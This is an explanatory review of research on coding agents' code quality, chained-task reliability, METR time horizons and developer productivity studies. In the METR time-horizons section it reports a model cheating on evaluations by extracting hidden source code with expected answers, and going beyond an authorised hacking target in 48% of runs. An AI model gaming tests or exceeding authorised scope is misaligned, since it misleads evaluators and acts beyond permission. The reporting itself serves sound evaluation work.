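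Splitting the original third function into three smaller ones, with complexities of 5, 5 and 4, would have cut erosion to zero without changing the number of branches in the program. For verbosity, suppose 10 of the program's 50 lines match a rule and 6 are duplicates, with 2 in both groups. Verbosity is then 14/50, or 0.28.

Erosion rose over the series in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. For example, the main function in one of Claude Opus 4.7's programs grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The first version used a standard Python module to read the user's command-line options. The last version read them in its own loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options when one small helper function would have been enough.

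For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python projects on GitHub at up to 30 points in their history:

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion rose over time | 77% of runs | 53% of projects |
| Verbosity rose over time | 75.5% of runs | 68% of projects |

Agents' code was about 2.0 times as eroded and 2.3 times as verbose as the human code. Human projects with fewer than 100 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity) had about the same erosion as those with over 10,000, so the fame of the human projects doesn't explain the difference. But the agents were writing small new programs, where one big function can hold most of the complexity, while many of the human projects were large and mature.

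The comparison of speed is weaker. Erosion grew about five times as fast per step in agents' code, but each of those steps adds a whole feature, while a step in a human project is the gap between two randomly chosen commits. High verbosity isn't always a sign of neglect. The popular Transformers library scores 0.45, about the same as the average agent, because it has a separate implementation for each family of models. Some newer models write less verbose code. According to Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, GPT-6 Astra's verbosity at its highest tested effort setting was 0.16, below the human average, though its erosion was still 0.56.

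The instructions could be part of the problem, because the standard prompt tells agents only to solve the specification and keep track of the packages they use. Orlanski and colleagues tried two alternative prompts on three OpenAI models. One lists habits to avoid, such as oversized functions and heavy nesting, and the other tells the agent to plan first and clean up the code once it works. With the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21.

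The programs started out cleaner under these prompts but generally got worse at about the same rate as without them. Only GPT-5.4, with the list of bad habits, improved its code over the series. The prompts also raised costs by 12% on average. GPT-5.5 solved 18 of the 196 steps with the list of bad habits, down from 29 without it. GPT-5.3-Codex solved the same number either way, so it's unclear whether asking for cleaner code generally makes agents less accurate.

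None of this shows that bad structure makes agents fail. Agents passed all the core tests at 64.6% of first steps but only 35.5% of last steps. Bad structure, earlier mistakes or harder requirements could each explain the drop. In an appendix, Orlanski and colleagues report a correlation of only −0.018 between erosion and the pass rate at the next step. Program length was a better predictor, at −0.212. Differences between models and problems could hide a real effect, so a better test would have the same agent do the same task starting from a well-structured and a badly structured version of the code.

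### Starting from the agent's code or the developers'

Pan and colleagues ran this kind of test in SWE-Maintain, released in October 2026. It has 100 series of three tasks each, taken from the histories of 50 Python projects. The agent does the second and third tasks twice, once starting from code that contains the developers' solutions to the earlier tasks and once from code that contains its own. Both runs use the same instructions and hidden tests, and every task begins in a new session.

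Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems, including Claude Code and OpenHands, each with two smaller models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This gave them 1,996 pairs of runs.

On the first task, where both runs start from identical code, the runs that would later use the agent's own code succeeded 1.8 percentage points more often. On later tasks, agents working from their own code solved the new task 5.6 points less often than agents in the other runs. This loss grew from 4.0 points on the second task to 7.2 on the third. When the earlier tests also had to pass, the overall loss was 14.0 points.

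The table divides the later tasks by whether the agent's starting code passed all the earlier tests. The agent succeeds if it solves the new task and every earlier test also passes.

| State of the agent's starting code | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All later tasks | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails an earlier test | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
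| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| Passes them, next task not already solved | 619 | 54.3% | 57.0% |

The last row leaves out tasks that the agent's earlier changes had already solved by chance, along with a few that Pan and colleagues couldn't check. On the remaining tasks, agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +6.1). The loss disappeared, as expected if inherited failures are its main cause.

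Part of the large loss in the second row follows from how success is defined, since an agent that starts with a failing test must repair it as well as complete the new task. But agents in this group also succeeded 7.6 points less often on the new task alone, so inherited failures made new work harder as well as going unrepaired.

### Most inherited failures were never working features

The agents solved only 43% of the first tasks on average, or close to half if we exclude Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure instead of choosing its own actions. At the second task, every inherited failure comes from a first task that the agent didn't solve. By the third, the agent may also have failed the second task or broken its solution to the first. The published success rates imply that about five-sixths of the starting points with inherited failures included an unsolved first task. Agents breaking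 their own earlier solutions could therefore be the whole problem in at most about one-sixth of these starting points.

Pan and colleagues also looked at how the preceding task had failed. In 28% of cases, the agent had made no valid change. In 38%, its code ran but gave wrong results. In 26%, the tests used a name, an attribute or a form of function call that the agent's code didn't have. Some of these may resemble the `get_annotation` problem in SWE-bench Verified, where the agent could not have known which name the tests would use. But such tests can't explain the whole effect, because agents still solved the new task 4.4 points less often when the code they inherited ran but gave wrong results.

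One case shows how an unfinished task can make the next one fail. The project `python-unidiff` reads files that list changes to code. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a function that reads such a list from text. The project's developers wrapped the text so the program could treat it like an open file. The agent split the text into lines, which removed the line endings, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to make another part of the program accept text. The agent succeeded when it started from the developers' code and used their method, but failed when it started from its own code, where it found and copied its earlier line-splitting.

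Pan and colleagues recommend running the tests of earlier tasks after every change. In `python-unidiff`, that would have helped only if someone other than the agent had written a correct test for the first task before the second began.

This explanation is fairly encouraging for people who expect coding to be solved soon. If most of the loss comes from tasks agents didn't finish, a model that gets better at single tasks will also leave fewer problems for later tasks. A model that solved 90% of first tasks would start only 10% of second tasks with an inherited failure, compared with 57% here. If the main cause were badly built code, better scores on single tasks would not necessarily reduce the loss.

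### Little of the code was the agents' own

However, code debt has little chance to appear in SWE-Maintain. The developers' solutions change a median of 17 lines, and the median project has 1,744 lines of Python. If an agent's changes are about as large, it has written only around 2% of a typical project when it starts the third task, and the rest still follows the developers' design. In SlopCodeBench, by contrast, the agent writes the whole program over as many as eight steps.

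The group that passed all earlier tests also has easier tasks. When agents started from the developers' code, they succeeded on 54.3% of the tasks in this group and 23.7% of those in the other. The comparison within the group is still fair because both runs do the same task. But it mostly covers changes that a small model could get right, and badly designed code may matter more when the next change is difficult.

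The result also depends on how success is measured. For the 2.7-point advantage, a task counted as solved only if all earlier tests also passed. When only the new task counted, agents did 1.1 points worse on their own code, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6. That is compatible with no loss, but also with a loss of nearly four points after only one or two small changes.

Pan and colleagues describe one case that does look like code debt. Claude Code, again running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to make a scheduling library, `parse-crontab`, work under Python 3. The developers added file-wide definitions for the names that Python 3 lacks, while the agent changed only the places that its task used. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later, the project gained code that relied on the developers' definitions, and the agent's version failed 8 of the 10 tests for the third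 task. The agent had fixed too little, but the comparison was also somewhat unfair to it, because the developers who wrote the new code knew that their own definitions were there.

Such cases were uncommon. Among the 619 pairs in the last row of the table, agents succeeded only when starting from the developers' code in 36 and only when starting from their own in 53. None of six properties of the agents' earlier changes, including their size and complexity, predicted the 36 failures. But agents were less likely to succeed only from their own code if their earlier change was more complex. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that structure matters.

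### Does better structure prevent failures?

A more direct test is to improve the structure of agents' code and see whether they make fewer mistakes. Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (*Metrics-in-the-Loop*, 2026) tried this in November with 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems and four smaller models. After each change, the researchers gave the agent a list of the functions it had just edited whose complexity was above 6 and asked it to simplify them. In the control runs, the agent received only general advice about readable code at the same points.

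With the list, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every step for all four models. GPT-6 Luna's final erosion was 0.70 with the general advice and almost zero with the list. Agents' code therefore doesn't have to get worse as they extend it, although prompts alone mostly failed to prevent that decline in Orlanski and colleagues' experiment.

But Luna's final programs passed the same share of hidden tests in both conditions (the interval on the difference was ±2.8 points). Averaged over the four models, the list raised the share by 0.3 points (interval −1.2 to +1.8). This is better evidence than the correlation in SlopCodeBench, because here the researchers changed the structure themselves. Over three to eight steps, the erosion SlopCodeBench measures seems to do little harm to correctness.

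It's less clear how much the agents really improved their code. As the example with three functions showed, splitting a function can remove erosion without making the program any simpler. Chapados and colleagues recalculated erosion as if every function called from only one place were still part of its caller. For three of the models, only 8% to 18% of the improvement remained. But those models' programs also had 14% to 21% fewer branches, so the agents had done more than move code around.

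Chapados and colleagues suggest two reasons why simpler code didn't lead to more correct code. The programs may be too small for structure to matter yet, and many failures come from misread specifications or missed special cases, which can occur in very simple code. The second reason fits SWE-Maintain well. The line-splitting function in `python-unidiff` was a single line, so restructuring it would not have made it correct.

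The first reason is harder to test, but one experiment used much larger programs. Trivedi and Schmitt (2026), in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, made clean and messy versions of six projects with roughly 26,000 to 137,000 lines each. Both versions of each project behaved the same way. Agents made clean code messy in three projects, by duplicating logic and merging functions, and cleaned up messy code in the other three. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 then attempted each of 33 tasks ten times in each version.

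The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests in the clean versions and 92.1% in the messy ones. Both researchers work at SonarSource, whose product they used to measure cleanliness, so the company had no commercial reason to want this result. But scores above 90% leave little room for a difference, and each run was a single task, so the study can't show what happens when an agent adds its own messy code for months.

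Some evidence on the other side comes from tasks in which the agent has to rework the messy code itself. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans*, Borg, Tornhill and colleagues (2026) asked mid-sized open models to restructure 5,000 short Python programs without changing what the programs do. The models were 15% to 30% less likely to break programs that scored at least 9 out of 10 on CodeHealth, a measure of how easily people can understand code. Two of the researchers work for CodeScene, which makes that measure. The programs solved different competition problems, so some may have been messy because the problem was hard.

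### Extra work instead of failed tasks

Pass rates can also understate the harm done by badly built code, since an agent may still succeed by doing more work. In Trivedi and Schmitt's experiment, Sonnet 4.6 used 7% to 8% fewer tokens on clean code and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. In one project, the cleanup had replaced two very long functions with short ones that call named helpers. The agent could search for the helper it needed, and on one task it read 35% fewer tokens.

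The savings varied widely by task, though. On clean code, the agent used anywhere from 47% fewer input tokens to 44% more. Clean code helped most when a change involved several modules. When the work was mostly in one complicated function, splitting it up saved nothing on average, because the agent then had to read more separate pieces.

The longer-running benchmarks give mixed evidence about effort. Pan and colleagues compared the 325 later tasks that agents solved from both starting points, and found that agents used only about 3% more tokens when working on their own code, a difference that could be due to chance. In SWE-Milestone, Deng and colleagues found that agents spent increasing effort on rework and error recovery, which they attribute to accumulated technical debt. But those agents were also working with inherited failures, so some of the extra effort may have gone into code that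 was wrong rather than badly designed. Pan and colleagues' comparison leaves out most such cases, but it ends after three small tasks.

Outdated instruction files, which tell agents how to work in a project, can also cause hidden losses. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) examines three outdated lines in such files. Agents followed an outdated test command almost every time and an outdated procedure in about two-thirds of runs. They did extra work but usually recovered, so project owners looking at the success rate would see no reason to correct the file. Badly structured code could go uncorrected in the same way if agents keep finding ways around it.

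A few per cent more tokens is a small expense for most teams, and none of these experiments shows that code debt has become a major cause of failed tasks. But they don't cover the case that worries critics most, a large program that agents have written and changed over many months. SWE-Maintain is too short and contains too little agent-written code to rule out serious problems in such a program. SlopCodeBench shows that code structure can decline quickly, but it doesn't show when the decline starts to matter.

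Ignoring the structure of code until it causes problems, then asking an agent to clean it up, could be risky. Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026), in *From Cosmetic to Structural*, had an agent restructure 24,620 single-file programs twice, once using its own judgment and once with a tool that reported structural faults. A cleanup counted as successful if it improved the CodeHealth score and the program still passed its tests. Overall, the tool raised the share of successful cleanups by 21 to 26 percentage points.

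In the worst code, the tool made the results worse because it led the agent to attempt deeper changes, which broke the program more often. The CodeHealth score below which this happened ranged from 4.9 in C++ to 7.1 in Python. However, the agent used a small open model and couldn't see the tests. A stronger agent that could run the tests after each step might safely restructure much worse code.

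## Is reliability rising as fast as capability?

If unfinished work causes most of the losses, agents should get better at long series of tasks as they finish more single tasks. We need scores from several generations of models on both to tell whether agents are improving as fast on long series as on single tasks.

### Comparing progress on different tests

Subtracting last year's percentage from this year's can be misleading. A model that scores 95% has only five points left to gain. On a very hard test, a model can improve a lot and still fail most of the tasks.

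Log-odds reduce this problem. If p is the solve rate, the odds of success are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Going from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds by 1.5. Going from 89% to 99% is also a gain of ten points, but it multiplies the odds by about 12, because the failure rate drops from 11% to 1%.

GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, more on single tasks than on chained ones. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of separate software tasks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 37.3% for Sol and 57.9% for Astra, a 2.3-fold increase in the odds of success. On SlopCodeBench, where the agent extends its own program, Snorkel AI reports 14.3% for Sol and 16.3% for Astra when the tests of every step so far must pass, a 1.2-fold increase in the odds. Measured in log-odds, the improvement on single tasks was about five times as large.

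Other single-task tests give a different answer, however:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal database migrations | 42.7% | 63.9% | 2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 37.3% | 57.9% | 2.3 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 (main set) | 47.5% | 53.3% | 1.3 |
| SlopCodeBench, all tests so far | 14.3% | 16.3% | 1.2 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 72.7% | 74.1% | 1.1 |

The gain on SlopCodeBench is much smaller than the gain on Terminal-Bench, about the same as on FrontierCode, and slightly larger than on DeepSWE, another coding benchmark. The result of comparing a chained test with a single isolated test therefore depends heavily on which isolated test is chosen. The FrontierCode gain may also be slightly inflated, because OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions to write clean, mergeable code.

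Log-odds also don't correct for tasks that nobody could solve from the instructions. Suppose a third of a benchmark's tasks have hidden tests for details that the specification leaves out. A model that improves from 90% to 97.5% on the fair tasks then improves only from 60% to 65% overall. Its odds of success more than quadruple on the fair tasks but rise by only about a quarter on the whole benchmark.

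An unfair test distorts scores more in a chained benchmark. Orlanski and colleagues rerun the tests from all earlier steps, so one unfair test at the first step would make every later step of that problem unsolvable under the strictest score. They reviewed each problem to check that agents could solve it and that its tests matched its specification, but they also expect agents to work out unstated special cases. In the code search problem, for instance, only an example shows how the tool should sort its matches.

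### A year of SlopCodeBench scores

Snorkel AI's November leaderboard includes several generations of models from the same two companies:

| Model and effort setting | Passes the step's own tests | Passes all tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 17.3% | 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 20.9% | 8.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 29.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, high | 21.9% | 9.7% |
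| GPT-5.5, high | 28.1% | 14.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 31.6% | 16.3% |

GPT-5.5 solved 29 of the benchmark's 196 steps (14.8%) and Astra solved 32 (16.3%). If we treat the steps as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to +9 percentage points, which is too wide to confirm the apparent plateau. Changing a model's effort setting can matter as much as changing the model. Astra solved 29 steps at medium effort and 32 at extra high, while Opus 5.5 solved 28 at medium and 25 at extra high.

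There is no detectable gain from GPT-5.5 to Astra, but the data don't rule one out. Astra's true odds of success could be almost twice those of GPT-5.5. A benchmark would need around 9,000 steps to reliably detect a gain of 1.5 points.

On the stricter score alone, Claude's rise from 18 solved steps to 28 could also be chance. The rise from 34 to 58 when only each step's own tests count is much harder to explain by chance. Opus 5.5 also cost less, at $0.99 per step compared with $2.53 for Opus 4.5.

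Because both scores come from the same runs, they give a fairer comparison than two separate benchmarks. If steps were independent and equally hard, the log-odds of completing a series would rise at least as fast as the log-odds of completing one step. For example, an agent that improves from 70% to 80% per step multiplies its odds of completing a step by 1.7. Its chance of completing five steps in a row rises from 17% to 33%, which multiplies those odds by 2.4. If the stricter score rose much more slowly in log-odds than the other, that would suggest progress on single steps was not fully carrying over to the series.

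Reliability does not consistently lag behind capability. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5, the odds of passing a step's own tests doubled, while the odds of passing all tests so far, a stricter measure, rose by a factor of 1.6. From GPT-5.2-Codex to Astra, the odds on the stricter measure rose slightly more, by a factor of 1.8 compared with 1.6 for a step's own tests. In both cases, the difference between the two factors could easily be due to chance.

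SlopCodeBench is also too hard for current models to show much about how they perform over a long series of steps. GPT-5.5 passed every test at only 29 steps. These came from 18 problems, an average of fewer than two each, and it solved no steps in the other 18. Its score therefore depends mostly on whether it gets the first step or two completely right. An agent could get much better at the seventh step without raising its score, because an unrepaired mistake from the first step would still count against it.

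The trend in code structure is mixed. Astra's verbosity was about half that of GPT-5.5, but its erosion was slightly higher. Opus 5.5's erosion was 0.70 at medium effort, the same as Opus 4.5's, and 0.50 at extra high effort, which cost four times as much and solved no more steps.

### Faster gains on other tests

Scores on other hard tests have risen much faster. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. It adjusts for differences in their difficulty, so it can still measure progress after models reach the ceiling on some of them. According to Epoch AI's September data, the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November its newsletter, The Epoch Brief, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That lead equals over four months of progress at the earlier pace.

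Epoch AI analyzed several measures, including this index, and found a clear acceleration that seemed to coincide with the 2024 release of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. It also warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Similarly, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 specifically on verifiable tasks. It is hard to verify whether a code change will make next year's work easier, so models could be improving at this part of maintenance more slowly than the index suggests.

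*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer to paid work. It gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about 27 times the odds of success. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 21% in the same results, so much of the rise came with a single new model.

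Neither index tests changes that build on earlier ones. The Epoch index mostly combines benchmarks made of separate tasks. In the Remote Labor Index, the agent delivers each project once and never has to add features later, and many of its projects aren't programming.

But the Remote Labor Index shows that a very low score can rise quickly. Its projects, like a series of changes, can fail because of one bad part. In late 2025, the 2.5% was good evidence that agents were nowhere near doing whole jobs, but it would have been wrong to infer that the score would rise slowly. Likewise, we can't tell from the 16.3% on SlopCodeBench how soon agents will reach 50%.

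### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizons measure how long a task can be before an agent becomes likely to fail. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it estimates them. METR first finds out how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. The agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time:

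P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For example, if h is four hours and β is 1, the agent has a 50% chance of completing a four-hour task and an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task.

A four-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people four hours, not to how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The human times come from people who are new to the code, so someone who knows the project might finish a four-hour task in much less time.

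METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic grading. Some require a series of dependent steps, such as debugging a system in which each fix reveals another problem. But METR doesn't ask the agent to build on code it wrote in an earlier task, so a longer time horizon is only indirect evidence of how well it can maintain software.

Horizons have grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later. In January, Cotra had forecast that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a horizon of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours.

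By then, METR was running out of hard tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. Frequent cheating also complicated METR's (2026) June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

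For a user who needs reliable work, cheating should count as failure. Cheating may be declining quickly. OpenAI tested whether models stay within bounds on a hard or impossible hacking task. Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did.

In November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the assessment includes much longer tasks and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish some that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If a working week means 40 hours, progress in 2026 was near the top of the range Cotra expected.

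The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

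### Is the gap between 50% and 80% widening?

If reliability were falling behind capability, the 80% horizon should grow more slowly than the 50% horizon, and the ratio between them should rise. METR describes the two trends as very similar. Some early 2026 figures seem to contradict this:

| Model and method | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (2025) | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
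| GPT-5 (2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Opus 4.6, standard curve | 12 h | 1 h 10 min | 10 |
| Opus 4.6, corrected for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 6 |
| Opus 4.6, same slope for all models | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 35 min | 5 |

The 2025 figures come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and METR measured them on an earlier, smaller set of tasks. On the standard curve, the 50% horizon grew almost eightfold from o3 to Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon grew only three and a half times. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* found this odd because the two horizons had historically moved together, and passed on a friend's suggestion that measurement noise had inflated the recent 50% estimates.

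A March analysis by METR (2026) supports that suggestion. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that should have been very easy. The standard curve can fit such failures only by becoming flatter overall, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR replaced all of the model's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon rose to over 2 hours.

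METR also tried giving every model the same slope (the last row of the table). This method can't detect a change in the ratio because a common slope keeps it constant by assumption. But it predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the other methods METR tried. There is therefore little reason to believe that the ratio doubled, although it could have changed by an amount too small to distinguish from noise.

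The failures on easy tasks still matter for maintenance. Many everyday changes are small, and a team that hands an agent hundreds of them will notice if it fails a few for no obvious reason. Faulty tasks may explain some of the failures, but the rest are the kind that would make people keep checking an agent's work.

Equal ratios between horizons, like equal differences between percentages, don't always represent equal gains. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. An 80% horizon that has just passed 30 minutes may grow more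 slowly for a while even if models are improving as fast as before.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap is much larger in real work. It uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of research tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

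The slower growth is some of the better evidence that reliability is lagging in practice, because it comes from work the companies needed done. But Naam compares it with METR-style horizons that were inferred from the Epoch index rather than measured directly by METR. Four months is a short period, and the tasks are AI research, not a series of changes to one codebase.

Even an 80% horizon is a low standard for maintenance, because an agent that fails one change in five will rarely get through a long series of changes without a failure. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, since this would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate. Extending the existing curves to 99% doesn't give a reliable figure either, because for Opus 4.6 the standard curve gives about 19 seconds and the common slope gives about 2 minutes.

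### Success on every try

Another way to measure reliability is to have an agent repeat the same task from the same starting point. If it succeeds on a given task with probability p, and the tries are independent, then:

- Chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ
- Chance of success on all k tries = pᵏ

The chance that an agent succeeds on all k attempts at a task matters more to a team that wants to stop checking the agent's work. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, that chance is pᵏ. For a whole benchmark, a tester should calculate pᵏ for each task and then average the results, because agents succeed much more often on some tasks than on others.

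In METR's data on GPT-5, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each mixed task, its average success rate on a single try would be 50%, and it would succeed on all three of three tries on 37.5% of tasks. With a 50% chance on every task, the second figure would be only 12.5%. The agent was therefore much more consistent than its average suggests, but a user would still need to know in advance which tasks it could reliably complete.

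With only a few tries per task, raising an agent's observed success rate to the power k overestimates, on average, its consistency, meaning its chance of succeeding on all k tries. If the agent succeeds on c of n tries, an unbiased estimate of that chance is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries from n. For four successes in six tries and k = 3, this gives 4/20, or 20%, whereas cubing the success rate gives about 30%.

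Labs more often publish the chance that at least one of several tries succeeds, but we can sometimes use it to calculate limits on consistency. SRE-Bench tests whether a model can work out a program's logic without its source code. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeds 88.0% of the time on a single try, and at least once in four tries 99.2% of the time. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are 55.9% and 68.7%.

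If the single-attempt figures are averages over the same four tries, Astra was more consistent than Sol, solving a larger share of tasks (a) on all four. Any other task that Astra solved at least once had at most three successes, so a + 0.75 × (0.992 − a) must be at least 0.88, which makes a at least 54%. Any other task that Sol solved had at least one success, so a + 0.25 × (0.687 − a) can be at most 0.559, which makes a at most 52%.

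That is good evidence that reliability on repeated tries rose between these two models. It doesn't show whether reliability rose as fast as single-try success, because the possible range is wide for both models (54% to 84% for Astra and 18% to 52% for Sol). Senior SWE-Bench already reports success on all three tries, so its results for later models could show a trend on ordinary programming tasks.

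Repeated tries can't detect code debt, though, because each one starts from the same clean code and nobody extends the result.

### Is chained work falling further behind?

The evidence that reliability is rising more slowly than capability comes mainly from the contrast between SlopCodeBench and Terminal-Bench and from Naam's OpenAI figures. The contrast depends on which isolated test we choose, and Naam's figures cover four months of a different kind of work. This gives us some reason to suspect that reliability is lagging, but not to be very confident of it.

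There is somewhat better evidence that models are improving quickly at chained work, but not that they are catching up with their performance on isolated tasks. On SWE-CI, each company's newer models beat its older ones, with larger gains in 2026. MirrorCode estimates that the best score on long builds rose from about 30% to 56% in a year, although the requirements in those builds never change. Neither result includes the same models' progress on comparable isolated tasks.

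METR's horizons, the Epoch index and the Remote Labor Index can't settle the question, because none of them requires an agent to build on its own earlier code. The 50% and 80% horizons are evidence against a large and growing reliability gap on self-contained tasks. For chained tasks, the evidence establishes that the gap is wide, but not whether it is growing or shrinking.

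## What is seen in companies and open-source projects

In most of the benchmarks described so far, the agent worked alone. In companies and open-source projects, people choose the tasks, read at least some of the changes and repair what breaks, often with help from other models. Field studies therefore show what people and agents achieve together. These studies depend on what companies and websites record, such as pull requests, releases and edits to old lines. None of these records directly measures how hard a program is to maintain.

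### Do developers get more done?

METR ran the best-known experiment on this question in the first half of 2025. Willison says METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, took tasks from their own projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Domenic, one of the participants, says there were 246 tasks. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers thought AI had made them faster, and their estimates of its effect on their time were about 40 percentage points too favourable on average.

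That result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change, but METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than these estimates.

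The trial probably understates the gain because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to stay out of it. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had prohibited AI. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

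Something similar had happened in the first trial, where the participant who wrote *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. This problem gets worse as models improve, so METR has turned to other methods, which have their own weaknesses. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates that Claude Code made seven METR staff 1.5 to 13 times faster on the tasks they gave it. The paper treats this as a soft upper limit on their real productivity gain, since people may give an agent work they would otherwise have skipped.

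In METR's (2026) survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded. METR's own staff, who knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025, reported the smallest gains in value.

The survey on AI-written code that Undo commissioned in October 2026 deserves even less weight. Undo sells debugging software, so it gains customers if people believe that such code is hard to debug. Developers' impressions can also be far from measured results, as METR's first trial showed.

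Company records don't rely on people's impressions, which can be wrong. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for unlimited use of Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent) and Claude Code, so its results are probably better than average.

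He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then adjusted for the change in output among co-workers whose use of AI had stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those co-workers go from 20 to 22. The developer's output grew by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.1, so the estimated gain from AI is about 36% (1.5/1.1). This removes the effect of anything that changed for everybody, including the order itself. But developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the estimate is less certain than one from a randomised trial.

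The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers' main estimate is that AI raised this number by 46%, with much of the gain coming after months of use. Estimates from other methods of the average increase from starting to use AI range from 14% to 42%, and the lowest could be due to chance.

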